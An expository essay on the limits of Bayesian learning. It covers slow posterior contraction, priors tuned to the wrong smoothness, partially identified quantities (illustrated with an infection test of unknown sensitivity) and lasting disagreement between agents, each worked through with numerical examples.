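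Even when the assumptions hold, the conditions can be hard to check. *Information Consistency of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods* (2008) calls them subtle, unintuitive and hard to validate for concrete models. Failing to verify them proves little about convergence, as Coram and Lalley's priors show. Experts also make mistakes. In November 2026, Mildner's *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* used a counterexample with only one coin to refute a theorem about the speed of Bayesian learning that Cosma Shalizi had published in 2009.

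### A coin that takes a million tosses

Suppose Fay is certain that a coin's chance of heads p lies between 1/4 and 3/4, and her prior density is proportional to

exp(−1/|p − ½|⁴)

Her prior density is zero at exactly one half and positive everywhere else in the range. If the coin is fair, the truth lies in the Kullback–Leibler support of her prior, because every interval around one half has positive probability. Schwartz's theorem therefore guarantees that her posterior will converge to one half. But the prior probability within ε of one half is roughly exp(−1/ε⁴), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴³ for ε = 0.1.

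After n tosses, the log likelihood of a chance at distance ε from one half is about 2nε² lower than that of one half. Fay's posterior is highest where the sum of this loss and the prior penalty, 1/ε⁴, is smallest, which is at a distance of about n^(−1/6). For roughly the first 3,000 tosses, it is highest at the ends of the range. After a million tosses, it has peaks near 0.4 and 0.6. If 500,010 of them were heads, Fay prefers 0.6 to 0.4 by about 3,000 to 1, and is almost certain that the chance is within 0.001 of the peak near 0.6. Her error is then about 0.1, and she needs 64 million tosses in total to halve it.

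Mildner uses a family of priors that includes Fay's. In Fay's case, Shalizi's theorem would imply that the posterior ends up within a distance proportional to n^(−1/4) of one half, but Mildner proves that the posterior probability of that region tends to zero. The theorem had left out any requirement on how much prior probability lies close to the truth. Ada's even prior avoids this problem because it gives a probability of about 2ε to the chances within ε of one half.

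### How fast the posterior can close in

A contraction rate is a sequence of distances εₙ, shrinking to zero, such that nearly all of the posterior lies within a fixed multiple of εₙ of the truth after n observations. In 2000, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart, in *Convergence Rates of Posterior Distributions*, gave the theorem that most work on such rates uses. It applies to independent observations and to rates slower than 1/√n, and it has two main conditions:

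- At most exp(nεₙ²) balls of radius εₙ cover the hypotheses. The agent may leave out some hypotheses if their total prior probability is small enough.
- The prior gives probability at least exp(−Cnεₙ²), for some constant C, to hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is at most εₙ². The average square of the log likelihood ratio must also be at most εₙ².

The first condition measures how hard the problem is, and the second is the prior-mass condition. A hypothesis at distance εₙ loses about nεₙ² in log likelihood, so evidence can overcome a prior disadvantage of about that size but not a much larger one. For Fay, exp(−1/ε⁴) must be at least exp(−Cnε²), and solving for ε gives n^(−1/6) again.

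If a prior spread its probability evenly over exp(nεₙ²) balls, each ball would get about exp(−nεₙ²), and both conditions would hold at the same rate. A prior that heavily favours some regions should violate the second condition for some truths. Ghosal and colleagues admit that no exactly uniform prior exists in infinitely many dimensions, but conclude that a prior must be spread fairly evenly to attain the best rate everywhere.

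A counting argument gives the rate for an unknown function of d variables with β derivatives. Describing it to within ε takes about ε^(−d/β) numbers, because one can divide the domain into cells of width ε^(1/β) and record a few numbers for each. The logarithm of the number of balls grows in the same way. Setting ε^(−d/β) equal to nε² gives

ε = n^(−β/(2β + d))

Van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Information Rates of Nonparametric Gaussian Process Methods*, note that no method, Bayesian or not, can beat this rate for every function of the given smoothness. The table shows how many observations it takes to reduce the error that remains after 1,000.

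| Problem | Error falls like | To halve the error | To quarter it | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth model, finitely many parameters | n^(−1/2) | 4,000 | 16,000 | 100,000 |
| Once-smooth function of one variable | n^(−1/3) | 8,000 | 64,000 | 1 million |
| Once-smooth function of ten variables | n^(−1/12) | 4.1 million | 17 billion | 10¹⁵ |
| Logarithmic rate | 1/log n | 1 million | 1 trillion | 10³⁰ |

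Halving the error takes 4 times the data in the first row and 4,096 times in the third. In the last row, it requires squaring the sample size. Starting from 1,000 observations, squaring takes less data than multiplying by 4,096, but each further halving squares the sample again. Logarithmic rates occur in severely ill-posed inverse problems, where very different causes have almost the same effects. One example is working out how heat was distributed in an object an hour ago from noisy measurements of its temperature now.

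When data are dependent, there may be no guaranteed rate of convergence. Mildner proves that posteriors contract under very general kinds of dependence, even when every hypothesis is wrong, but the rate depends on how fast averages over the data converge, and they can converge arbitrarily slowly.

These figures support the view that convergence theorems guarantee too little, but some of the slowness has nothing to do with priors. A non-Bayesian learning a rough function of ten variables also needs 4,096 times as much data to halve the error. Only slowness beyond what the problem requires can be attributed to the prior.

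### Priors tuned to the wrong smoothness

In a smooth model with finitely many parameters, two agents with different priors usually learn at the same rate. *Sparse Priors for Efficient Distribution Learning* (2026) contrasts this with nonparametric models, where the rate depends heavily on the prior.

Gaussian processes provide the best-studied example. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions under which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. One family, the Matérn processes, has a parameter α that sets how many derivatives a typical function has. If the true function has β derivatives, van der Vaart and van Zanten show that the error falls like

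n^(−min(α, β)/(2α + d))

This rate is the best possible only when α = β. For a function of one variable with one derivative, an agent with α = 1 needs 8 times the data to halve the error, while an agent with α = 4 needs 512 times. Assuming too little smoothness slows learning less in this case. If the function has four derivatives, the agent with α = 4 needs about 5 times the data and the agent with α = 1 needs 8 times. *Rates of contraction of posterior distributions based on Gaussian process priors* (2008) finds the same kind of dependence for priors that build functions from wavelet series.

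The squared-exponential process, a popular prior, produces functions with infinitely many derivatives. Its support contains every continuous function, and its posterior converges to whichever one is true. But if the true function has only finitely many derivatives, the error can shrink as a power of log n instead of a power of n, where n is the sample size. An agent guaranteed to reach the truth might therefore still have to square its sample size to halve its error.

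An agent that knows the smoothness of the true function can rescale its prior to match. *Bayesian inference with rescaled Gaussian process priors* (2007) proves that squeezing the squared-exponential process along its horizontal axis, by an amount that grows with n, makes its functions rough enough to restore the best rate up to logarithmic factors. An agent that doesn't know the smoothness can use an adaptive prior, which treats the amount of squeezing or the level of detail as another unknown and learns it from the data. *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors* (2026) derives a contraction rate for such a prior, using a modified posterior that raises the likelihood to a power. *Adaptive Resolution for Finite-Rank Gaussian Processes* (2025) puts a prior on the number of components used to approximate the function.

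Adaptive priors often recover nearly all the speed that a badly tuned prior loses. They can't beat the fastest rate the problem allows, so a problem with ten rough variables remains as hard as before. Some Bayesian methods don't reach that rate. Hjort, Holmes and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Nonparametrics*, a book introduction written around 2010, mention important problems where a Bayesian method converges to the truth but at a different rate from the usual non-Bayesian one.

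### Misplaced confidence along the way

Slow convergence does little harm if the agent accurately judges how far it may still be from the truth. A 95% credible set is a region to which the posterior assigns 95% probability. In smooth models with finitely many parameters, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem implies that such a set contains the truth in about 95% of large samples. According to Diaconis and Freedman, Dennis Cox found in 1993 that this can fail badly for Gaussian priors over functions. The spread of the posterior around its mean may bear little relation to the distance between that mean and the truth.

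A Gaussian process with fixed settings and known noise shows how this happens. The width of its posterior depends on where the agent took its measurements but not on the values it measured, so a poor fit doesn't make the agent less confident. For the agent with α = 4 and one of the hardest once-smooth functions, a thousandfold increase in sample size shrinks the posterior's width by a factor of about 22, which would be appropriate if the function had four derivatives. The actual error shrinks by a factor of only about 2. More data therefore leave the truth further outside the credible set, relative to its width, and the agent would offer increasingly long odds against the truth.

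An adaptive prior reduces this problem but can't remove it for every function. A function may look smooth at every scale the current sample can resolve but be rough at finer scales. The agent then infers that the function is smooth and reports a narrow credible set, which may exclude the true function because of the finer detail.

An agent that learns the whole unknown quickly doesn't necessarily learn the feature that matters to a decision quickly. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes this as a major open problem. The standard theory mostly gives rates in distances such as the Hellinger distance, which don't directly determine how fast an agent learns a particular function of the unknown. For example, canonical correlation analysis looks for the combinations of two groups of variables that are most strongly related. An agent may learn the overall covariance at some rate without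 learning the leading combinations at that rate.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* shows that if the prior gives enough probability to a suitable neighbourhood of the truth, enlarging the agent's credible sets by the right amount makes them contain the truth with probability tending to one. This helps a statistician, who can report the enlarged sets. But an updating agent chooses its actions using the original posterior, so it would still accept bets as if the narrower sets were right.

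## Quantities the data cannot pin down

Data eventually overcome a slow prior because each new observation still adds some information about the truth. For some quantities, though, the available observations stop being informative before they settle the answer. A parameter is identified if the probability distribution of the data determines its value. If the distribution only narrows the parameter down to several values, the parameter is partially identified, and those values form its identified set.

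Without the identification that Doob's theorem assumes, part of the prior survives any amount of data.

### How data affect an unidentified quantity

Split the unknown into two parts. One part, φ, fixes the distribution of the data. The other, λ, makes no difference to that distribution once φ is given. The likelihood then depends on φ alone, and Bayes' theorem gives

p(φ, λ | data) ∝ p(data | φ) × p(φ) × p(λ | φ)

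The likelihood reweights the values of φ but never touches the last factor. For any given φ, the agent therefore believes the same about λ after seeing the data as before. Averaging over the agent's remaining uncertainty about φ gives

p(λ | data) = ∫ p(λ | φ) p(φ | data) dφ

Data can change beliefs about λ only by changing beliefs about φ. If the posterior for φ concentrates on the true value φ₀, and p(λ | φ) varies smoothly with φ, the posterior for λ tends to p(λ | φ₀), the agent's prior for λ given the true φ. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call this conditional prior unrevisable.

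An agent can still learn about λ if its prior links λ to φ, because finding out φ then shifts its beliefs about λ as well. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) describes the data in this case as informative about λ marginally but not conditionally on φ. If the prior treats λ and φ as independent, p(λ | φ₀) is just p(λ), and the data don't change the agent's beliefs about λ.

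Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, warns that there is "no Bayesian free lunch": an agent with a proper prior can always compute a posterior, but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. When λ is continuous, one such quantity is its percentile in the agent's prior conditional on φ. Whatever φ is, the agent gives probability one quarter to λ being in the top quarter of these percentiles, so no evidence about φ can change that probability.

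### A test with unknown sensitivity

Suppose a health agency tests randomly chosen members of a large population for an infection. The test has no false positives, but it misses some infected people. Its sensitivity, the share of infected people who test positive, is somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The rate of positive results is the prevalence of the infection multiplied by the sensitivity.

With unlimited testing, the agency learns that the positive rate φ is exactly 0.3. The prevalence λ is then 0.3 if the test catches every infected person and 0.6 if it catches half of them. Every value in between fits the data equally well, so the identified set for λ runs from 0.3 to 0.6.

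Two advisers, Gita and Hugo, both give the sensitivity a uniform prior between 0.5 and 1, independent of the prevalence. Gita's prior for the prevalence is uniform between 0 and 1. Hugo expects the infection to be rare and uses Beta(1,9), which has a mean of 0.1.

For a prevalence of x, the sensitivity must be 0.3/x. The higher the prevalence, the narrower the band of sensitivities that produces a positive rate close to 0.3, and the width of this band is proportional to 1/x. The limiting density for the prevalence is therefore proportional to

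(prior density at x) / x, for x between 0.3 and 0.6

For Gita this is 1/x, with a mean of 0.3/log 2, or about 0.43. For Hugo it is (1 − x)⁸/x, with a mean of about 0.36.

| | Gita | Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| Expected prevalence before testing | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Expected prevalence with unlimited data | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Expected sensitivity before testing | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Expected sensitivity with unlimited data | 0.72 | 0.85 |
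| Probability of a prevalence above 0.4 before testing | 60% | 1% |
| Probability of a prevalence above 0.4 with unlimited data | 58% | 20% |

The data narrow the gap between Gita's and Hugo's estimates of prevalence from 0.40 to 0.07. More tests would barely change this gap, because after 1,000 tests with 300 positives, both estimates are already within 0.01 of their limits. The data also make Gita and Hugo disagree about the test's sensitivity, although they began with identical beliefs about it. Hugo, who finds a high prevalence hard to believe, raises his estimate of the sensitivity, while Gita slightly lowers hers.

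Suppose treating the whole population costs $40 per person, and each infected person left untreated costs $100. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected prevalence is above 0.4, so Gita treats and Hugo does not. If the true prevalence is 0.5, Hugo's choice wastes $10 per person. If it is one third, Gita's choice wastes about $7 per person. Gita and Hugo will disagree at every treatment cost between $36 and $43 per person, however many people they test, whereas enough data could make the range of ticket prices at which Ada and Ben disagreed as narrow as anyone liked.

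Neither adviser can avoid this by choosing a neutral prior. Gita's priors are flat for both unknowns, yet they lead her to assign 58% probability to the lower half of the identified set. An agent with flat priors for the sensitivity and the positive rate, rather than for the sensitivity and the prevalence, would end up with an expected prevalence of 0.42. Moon and Schorfheide, in the 2009 version of their paper on partial identification, describe avoiding such accidental weighting as the main challenge for Bayesian inference in these models.

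An agent could also remove this uncertainty by assuming a value for the sensitivity, which economists call an identifying assumption. Someone certain that the sensitivity is 0.75 would become certain that the prevalence is 0.4. The posterior for the prevalence would then be as narrow as the one for a coin's bias, but all the information that separates 0.4 from 0.35 or 0.5 would come from the assumption.

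### Intervals that leave out part of the range

A 95% confidence set comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95% of samples, whatever that value is. Where the Bernstein–von Mises theorem applies, 95% credible sets also do this in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, show that this agreement does not hold under partial identification. The smallest credible sets leave out part of the identified set, while confidence sets extend beyond it.

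With unlimited data, Gita's shortest 90% credible interval for the prevalence runs from 0.30 to 0.56, and Hugo's from 0.30 to 0.44. If the true prevalence is 0.5, Hugo's interval excludes it in almost every large sample. His interval is consistent with his own beliefs, because he gives only a 10% probability to values above 0.44. But a reader who takes it as a summary of the test results will be misled, since the results don't favor 0.40 over 0.50.

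A confidence interval must achieve its stated coverage at every point of the identified set, including the ends. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 and the prevalence is 0.6. The agency estimates the upper end as twice the observed positive rate. This estimate falls below 0.6 in about half of all samples, so an interval that stopped there would miss the true prevalence in those samples. The agency has to add a margin at both ends to get 90% coverage. After 1,000 tests with 300 positives, the interval is roughly 0.28 to 0.64, and it shrinks towards the range from 0.3 to 0.6 as testing continues.

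The prior's lasting influence can be hard to see in a small sample. Moon and Schorfheide simulate an industry in which two firms decide whether to enter each of many markets. In some markets, either firm could profit alone, but both would lose money if they both entered. The model doesn't specify which firm enters these markets, so data on entry only bound the firms' profitability. Moon and Schorfheide tried three priors for how often the first firm gets such a market. With 50 markets, the choice of prior had some effect on the posterior for profitability, but uncertainty about the entry rates mattered more. With more markets, that uncertainty fades but the effect of the prior remains. An analyst who checked only 50 markets could therefore conclude that the prior matters little, even though its relative importance grows with the sample.

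Moon and Schorfheide recommend reporting an estimate of the identified set and information about the conditional prior alongside any credible set. Hugo would then publish the range from 0.3 to 0.6 next to his own interval and note that his doubts about common infections account for the difference.

### Whether the remaining weighting is useful

Once φ is known, the agent's beliefs still favour some values in the identified set over others. Statisticians disagree about whether this weighting is useful. Gustafson (2014) defends it in *Bayesian inference in partially identified models*, scoring an agent by the average logarithm of the density it gives to the true value. If the true value is drawn from the agent's own prior, no other way of using the data scores higher than the posterior.

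Gustafson measures the advantage in a randomised trial with imperfect compliance. Some people never take the treatment, some always take it, and the rest do as the trial assigns them. The trial shows how large each group is, but nobody observes how never-takers would fare with the treatment or how always-takers would fare without it. The average effect of treatment on the whole population is therefore only partially identified. In Gustafson's simulations, the limiting posterior density at the true effect is typically about 12% higher than that of a uniform distribution over the identified set. Most of the gain comes from combining the prior with the location of the set. About 2% comes from information in the trial results that the set doesn't capture, because different results can give the same identified set but different posteriors across it.

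These averages assume that the agent's prior matches the process that generates the truth. Gustafson also tries a mismatch, in which never-takers and always-takers are much rarer than the prior suggests, and the posterior still beats the uniform distribution. But a mismatch in the weighting itself can do much more damage. Among cases where the positive rate turns out to be 0.3, if the true prevalence is drawn from Hugo's prior, his limiting density at the true value is typically about 1.9 times that of a uniform distribution between 0.3 and 0.6. If the prevalence is drawn from Gita's prior instead, his density is typically only 0.56 times the uniform one. The weighting is useful to someone with good reasons for the prior behind it, but the tests can't provide those reasons.

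Giacomini and Kitagawa propose that an agent without such reasons use many priors. The agent keeps a single prior for φ, which the data will correct, and combines it with every conditional prior that puts λ inside the identified set. It then updates each combination and reports the range of answers. In large samples, the range of posterior means converges to the identified set, or to the smallest interval containing it if the set has gaps. In the infection example, the expected prevalence can be anything from 0.3 to 0.6, and the probability that the prevalence exceeds 0.4 can be anything from 0 to 1.

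That accurately describes what the tests reveal, but the agency still has to decide whether to treat. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics*, review decision rules for agents with several priors. One rule picks the act with the smallest worst-case expected loss across those priors. Treating costs $40 per person under any prior, while not treating could cost up to $60, so the agency treats, as would someone certain that the sensitivity was 0.5. With this rule, the agency doesn't have to choose a prior within the identified set, but its decision depends on the most pessimistic one.

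Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019), in *Estimation under Ambiguity*, propose a compromise between using a single prior and allowing any prior over the identified set. The agent starts from a benchmark prior and also considers others within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of it. An agent that partly trusts Hugo's view of the infection could give it some influence without fully adopting it. But the agent must choose how large a divergence to allow, and the data don't correct that choice either.

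Kline and Tamer's (2016) *Bayesian Inference in a Class of Partially Identified Models* avoids priors for λ by assigning posterior probabilities to claims about the identified set instead of claims about λ. Since φ determines the set, the set is itself identified, and the prior washes out as usual. With unlimited data, Gita and Hugo would both assign probability 1 to the claim that every prevalence consistent with the tests is above 0.25, probability 0 to the claim that every such prevalence is above 0.4, and probability 1 to the claim that at least one is above 0.4. As Kline and Tamer acknowledge, distinguishing between values inside the set requires further prior information. Their approach makes the published findings independent of the prior, but the agency's decision still depends on something besides those findings.

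### When several priors disagree with their own plan

One difficulty with using a set of priors is that, under a worst-case rule, the value an agent assigns to a fixed act can depend on whether it evaluates the act before the data arrive or evaluates it after each possible result and averages the answers. With a single prior, both methods give the same value.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (Lim, 2026) gives an example of applying a study to a different population. A policy's effect in the study population is either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of its effect in the study population. The study's result is either good or bad news, and it indicates the correct study effect with some probability p. Under each of the decision maker's priors, the effect in the target population averages zero. The expected target effect is therefore −t if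 the study effect is −2 and t if it is 2, where t ranges from 1 to 3 across the priors.

Before the study, approving the policy regardless of the findings has an expected effect of zero under every prior, so it is exactly as good as rejecting it regardless. When p is 0.9, the worst prior after bad news has t = 3 and gives an expected effect of −2.4. After good news, the worst prior has t = 1 and gives 0.8. The average is −0.8, so approval now looks worse than rejection. This happens because evaluating approval after the results allows a different prior to be used for each result, even though no single prior in the set gives both figures.

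The discrepancy grows as the study becomes more informative. Lim argues that one should apply the worst-case rule after seeing the data only if mixing priors in this way never produces a belief outside the original set. Giacomini and Kitagawa's set meets this condition because it already contains every way of spreading probability within the identified sets. The set in the example does not, because the decision maker believes that the effects average zero, so the probabilities a prior can assign in one case depend on those it assigns in the other.

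### A study of central bankers' discussions

The part of the prior that data cannot revise matters more in some applications than in others. *Robust Machine Learning Algorithms for Text Analysis* (Ke, Montiel Olea and Nesbit, 2022) examines Latent Dirichlet Allocation, a popular Bayesian method for sorting text into topics. The model treats each topic as a probability distribution over words and each document as a mixture of topics. Together these determine the probability of each word in each document, which is all that can be learned from the text. Ke and colleagues prove that, for most parameter values, different topics mixed in different proportions can give exactly the same word probabilities. Collecting more documents need not narrow the range of topics and proportions that fit the data.

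They apply this to earlier work by Hansen, McMahon and Prat on how the US Federal Reserve's October 1993 decision to release transcripts of its policy committee's meetings affected the members' discussions. The measure is the Herfindahl index, which is high when a discussion concentrates on a few topics. With the usual priors, the index changed by an estimated 31%, with a 95% credible interval from 29% to 33%.

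Ke and colleagues then hold the prior for the word probabilities fixed and vary everything else. The estimate ranges from 23% to 32%, and an interval that has at least 95% probability under every one of these priors runs from 19% to 35%. That interval is 16 percentage points wide, compared with 4 for the usual one, so much of the apparent precision came from the usual prior. The main finding still holds, since the index changed substantially under all the priors. Some other quantities they examine are less robust.

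### Whether predictions are enough

A follower of de Finetti might object that all this concerns something nobody observes. Gita's and Hugo's priors for the positive rate rule out the same possibilities, so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies, and their predictions for all future results of this test merge. They would soon pay nearly the same price for a bet on the next result. If a parameter matters only because it helps predict observations, then the data have removed the prior's influence on everything that matters.

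This reply works as long as the agent's payoffs depend only on more observations of the same kind. It fails when the agent has to choose whether to do something it has never seen done. Suppose the agency can switch to a perfect test. Gita predicts that it would find about 43 positives per 100 people, and Hugo predicts about 36. These predictions are about observable events, but running the old test will not bring the two advisers to agree on them, because their predictions have merged only for the old testing procedure. Using the perfect test on a few thousand people would resolve the disagreement, but neither theorem implies that an agent will choose to collect such data.

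The trial with imperfect compliance gives a case with more at stake. Suppose 40% of people are never-takers and the other 60% comply. Half of each group recover without the treatment, and 70% of compliers recover with it. A government is considering making the treatment compulsory. The share of the population that would then recover is

0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × r = 0.42 + 0.4r

where r is the recovery rate of never-takers who receive the treatment. No result of this trial depends on r, so the recovery rate under compulsion could be anywhere from 42% to 82%. With a uniform prior for r, independent of everything the trial measures, the expected rate is 62%, and compulsion looks better than leaving everyone untreated, which gives 50%. Someone else might suspect that never-takers refuse the treatment because it harms them, and expect r to be only 0.1. For that person the expected rate is 46%, and compulsion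 looks worse than no treatment at all. The two can agree about every outcome of an endless trial and still disagree about the law.

The data determine the recovery rate under the current, voluntary arrangement. If doctors offer everyone the treatment and people behave as they did in the trial, compliers will take it, never-takers won't, and 62% will recover. Both people agree on this figure, and their priors affect only their predictions for compulsion. The first is indifferent between the two policies because he expects the same recovery rate under each, while the second prefers the voluntary programme because he expects compulsion to lower the rate by 16 percentage points.

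Central banks face the same problem when they decide whether to change interest rates. Economists often forecast interest rates, prices and output from their past values with a vector autoregression. The data identify the forecasting equations and the pattern of forecast errors. But each error mixes several underlying shocks, such as a surprise decision by the bank and a change in consumer demand, and many ways of separating them fit the pattern equally well. Two economists can therefore make identical forecasts for an economy in which the bank behaves as usual and still disagree about what an unexpected rise in interest rates would do.

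Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show that a central bank can choose a path for interest rates without separating all the shocks. If it acts through a surprise in each period, it only needs to isolate the policy shock. If the data leave several possibilities for that shock, the choice still depends on how the bank weighs them. One rule Kitagawa and Martinalli study is to guard against the worst case.

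Many studies restrict only the directions in which some variables respond to a shock, then choose an apparently neutral prior for separating the shocks. *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions* notes that in some applications much of the apparent information in the posterior comes from this prior. When Giacomini and Kitagawa dropped the prior from a standard model of monetary policy, all their 90% regions for the response of output contained zero, so even the direction of the response was uncertain.

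Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain Identification*, calculate how strongly one must believe an identifying assumption to reach a definite conclusion. One common assumption is that prices don't react to a change in interest rates within the same period. In their standard monetary model, concluding that output falls after a rate rise requires a prior probability above 0.05 for that assumption. This threshold is low, and many economists would exceed it. But two economists whose priors fall on either side of it can study the same unlimited data and reach different conclusions about whether a rate rise would reduce output.

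## Agents who see the same evidence and never agree

Gita and Hugo could not settle the prevalence of an infection because they never learned how sensitive their test was. Much the same happens whenever people are unsure how their evidence relates to the question they want to answer. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* that economists who have read the same estimates often still disagree because they interpret them differently. The paper examines whether such disagreement can last when people are almost sure how to interpret the evidence.

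### Studies that might mislead

Suppose Ida and Jon want to know whether a subsidy raises investment, as it does in state A but not in state B. They read the same endless series of independent studies, each of which reports either an effect or no effect. In each state, studies report an effect at some fixed rate, but neither reader knows the rates. Each reader therefore has two probability densities over the possible rates, f_A for state A and f_B for state B. Acemoglu and colleagues assume full support, meaning that both densities are positive at every rate from 0 to 1.

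If k of the first n studies report an effect, the probability of that record in state A is

∫ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ f_A(p) dp

and the formula for state B has f_B in place of f_A. As n grows, pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ becomes concentrated around the observed share k/n, which tends to some long-run share ρ. Only the height of each density near ρ then matters. The two integrals approach f_A(ρ) and f_B(ρ), each multiplied by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' theorem:

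final odds of A against B = prior odds × f_A(ρ) / f_B(ρ)

In Savage's argument, every observation multiplied the odds again. Here the entire endless series multiplies them by one finite number.

Ida starts with a probability of 0.9 for A, and Jon starts with 0.1. If both think the observed share is equally likely in the two states, they stay at 0.9 and 0.1 forever. If both assign that share a density three times as high in B as in A, Ida's odds on A fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and Jon's fall from 1:9 to 1:27, or about 0.04.

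Full support keeps the ratio finite and above zero, so neither agent becomes certain, and their probabilities still differ except by coincidence. This difference alone may not matter much. If the ratio favoured A by 10,000 to one, both agents would end with a probability for A above 0.999.

### Certain of learning, and certain of disagreeing

Now suppose that Ida and Jon are nearly sure how to read the studies. Ida gives probability 0.99 to the studies being informative. In that case, between 70.5% and 71.5% of them report an effect if the subsidy works, and between 28.5% and 29.5% do if it does not. She gives the remaining 0.01 to the studies being worthless, in which case every rate of reported effects is equally likely whether or not the subsidy works. Jon agrees except that his ranges are 68.5% to 69.5% and 30.5% to 31.5%.

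If 71% of studies report an effect, Ida's density is about 99 in state A and 0.01 in state B. The ratio of about 9,900 makes her practically certain that the subsidy works. But 71% lies outside both of Jon's ranges, so his density there is 0.01 in either state. He concludes that the studies are worthless and returns to his prior of 0.1. He does the same at 29%, where Ida becomes nearly certain that the subsidy fails.

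Ida is therefore 99% sure that she will learn the truth and that Jon will not. Jon is just as sure that he will and Ida will not, because he expects a share of 69% or 31%, and at either one Ida would dismiss the studies and return to her prior of 0.9. Each expects a final gap of about 0.82, slightly wider than the initial 0.80.

Making Ida and Jon more certain does not bring them to agreement. Suppose the probability of worthless studies and the width of each range are both one in a million, and Ida and Jon expect rates a millionth above and below 70%, respectively. Each is then 99.9999% sure of learning the truth and equally sure that the other will not.

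Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, for every model in which agents know the rates exactly, some vanishingly small uncertainty about those rates would leave both agents nearly certain of substantial, lasting disagreement. Under any small uncertainty, each agent remains confident that it will learn the true state itself, provided it expects different rates in different states. They don't claim that every small uncertainty produces such disagreement. If Ida and Jon used the same ranges, for example, each would expect the other to learn too.

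### Agreement that comes and goes

The disagreement can take a long time to appear. The table shows Ida's and Jon's probabilities that the subsidy works when about 71% of studies report an effect.

| Studies | Reporting an effect | Ida | Jon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 7 | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 71 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 710 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 7,100 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
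| 100,000 | 71,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Seventy-one reports in 100 fit a rate of 69% almost as well as a rate of 71%, so at first Jon takes them as confirmation that the subsidy works. With 10,000 studies, chance moves the share by only about half a percentage point, so 71% is hard to reconcile with his ranges, and he increasingly suspects that the studies are worthless.

Acemoglu and colleagues show that if agents would agree when they were certain about the rates, a small enough uncertainty about those rates lets them agree closely for any chosen length of time before they diverge. In a similar example where the agents start at two thirds and one third, the expected gap between them first shrinks and later climbs towards five ninths. An observer who checked on Ida and Jon after 1,000 studies would conclude that their priors no longer mattered.

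### How much a surprise proves

Jon's ranges have sharp edges, and he learns nothing about the subsidy from a share just outside them. Suppose instead that the true rate equals the rate an agent expects plus a random error, usually small. Ida expects 75% if the subsidy works and 25% if it doesn't, and Jon expects 65% and 35%. When 75% of studies report an effect, Jon's error is 10 points if the subsidy works and 40 points if it doesn't. How much more likely he considers the smaller error depends on the tails of his error distribution.

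If he thinks the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 5 points, the smaller error is about 10¹³ times as likely. With a standard deviation of 1 point, the ratio is more than 10³²⁵. The surer he was of his expected rates, the more strongly the surprise favours A, so he ends up agreeing with Ida. Other distributions with exponentially falling tails have the same effect.

Polynomial tails fall much more slowly. Under a Cauchy distribution, the density of a large error falls with the square of its size, so the ratio tends to (40/10)², or 16, as the typical error shrinks. Jon's final probability is then about 0.64, while Ida's is close to 1. Making Jon even surer of his expected rates leaves the ratio at 16, because it lowers the density of both errors by the same factor.

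Someone can easily end up with such tails without holding an unusual opinion, just by being unsure how wrong they might be. Acemoglu and colleagues note that the t-distribution, which has polynomial tails, arises from a normal distribution whose variance is unknown.

The Cauchy case also limits the result. If Ida and Jon expected 71% and 69%, the ratio at Ida's share would be (40/2)², or 400, and Jon would end at about 0.98. Near-certain disagreement between people with almost identical expectations therefore requires something like the sharp-edged ranges, where a tiny change in the long-run share reverses an agent's conclusion.

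### The same forecasts, different conclusions

After 100,000 studies, Ida and Jon both put the probability that the next one will report an effect at about 0.71. As with Gita and Hugo, their forecasts merge by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, but they can still disagree about the subsidy because either state could produce a share of 71%.

Acemoglu and colleagues use a trading example to show that expecting to disagree can change behaviour before any evidence arrives. Suppose Jon owns an asset that pays $1 if the subsidy works, and Ida can offer to buy it now or after the studies. He'll accept 10 cents now, which gives her an expected gain of 80 cents. If both knew the rates exactly, she would buy at once, because after the studies they would value the asset equally and she would gain nothing by trading. With the small uncertainty described above, she expects the studies to show her whether the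 subsidy works. If it does, she expects Jon to still sell for 10 cents, and if it doesn't, she won't buy. Her expected gain from waiting is about 0.9 × 90 cents, or 81 cents, so she waits.

### Whether full support allows too much

An obvious objection is that full support makes Ida and Jon take seriously the absurd possibility that studies report effects more often when subsidies don't work. A theorem in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006), an earlier version of the paper, supports this objection. If both agents are certain that each state produces its own signal more than half the time, both expect to learn the truth and to agree, even if they don't know the exact rates.

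The 2016 paper defends the assumption with the case of a university president who is told that a journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there count in a candidate's favour and five count for more, but two thousand would make the president doubt that the journal is so selective. An agent who is certain how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis can't have such doubts. Suppose someone is sure that 70% of studies will report an effect if the subsidy works and 30% will if it doesn't, and then 600 of 1,000 studies report one. That is almost seven standard deviations below the number expected if the subsidy works, but it still multiplies the odds that it works by about 10⁷³. If the share stays at 60%, this person will keep forecasting that 70% of future studies will report an effect.

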